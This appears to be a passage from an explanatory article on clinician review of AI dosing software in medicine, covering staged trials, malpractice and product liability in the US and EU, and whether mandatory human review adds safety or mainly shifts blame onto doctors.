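Checking afterwards also protects only later patients when an error causes harm quickly. A physician who finds a bad acne prescription the next day can usually correct it, but a next-day review cannot help a patient whose blood pressure collapsed within minutes of a vasopressor change. A staged trial of dosing software would need more patients at each stage and a limit on errors beyond which the software returned to full review. Reviewers would also have to look actively for unsafe doses, since a physician who approves the first 100 doses out of habit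 provides little evidence for relaxing the checks.

### Who is liable?

American courts generally ask whether a doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. A doctor who orders a massive overdose is unlikely to escape liability by saying that the software recommended it. A doctor who rejects good advice from the software and gives standard treatment is fairly safe from liability for now. That could change if trials proved that a system saved lives and guidelines recommended it, because rejecting its advice without a reason might then count as negligence.

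This gives doctors an incentive to reject unusual advice, including advice that would improve on current practice. But if they must type a reason in the software's log for every override but not for accepting a dose, they also have an incentive to accept, because accepting is quicker and leaves less for a lawyer to question.

A patient may also sue the hospital for its staff's mistakes or for choosing or maintaining the software badly, or sue the maker for a defective product. The maker may argue that it warned the doctor, who made the final decision. American courts disagree on when software counts as a product. Full FDA approval of a class III device blocks many state-law claims against its maker, but makers of exempt software do not have this protection.

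In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Injured patients have to show a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. Courts still judge whether the doctor was negligent under national law, so a patient may have claims against both the maker and the doctor.

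### Does review add safety or move the blame?

Critics argue that a legal duty to review places too little responsibility on everyone but the doctor. The maker can sell its product as advice and the hospital can cite its policy, but the doctor signed the order. That doctor may have had a minute to look at the dose and no way to discover an error in the processing of the training records. One expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

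The main reply is that review does stop some harm. Doctors on the mock ward stopped most of the extreme doses, and a doctor who is responsible for the patient has a reason and the authority to refuse. The law also provides other safeguards. The AI Act will require testing, risk management and suitable training data, and the FDA keeps urgent systems under device regulation because it doubts that clinicians have time to review the systems' advice.

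This supports keeping the doctor, but it is a weaker reason to exempt software because a doctor could review it. The American exemption relies most on review when decisions are not urgent, which is also when a doctor might approve plausible doses out of habit. Regulators could help address this by asking makers to measure the share of deliberately unsafe doses, mixed in at a realistic rate, that clinicians stop. The AI Act already requires makers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, and this share could be one of those metrics.
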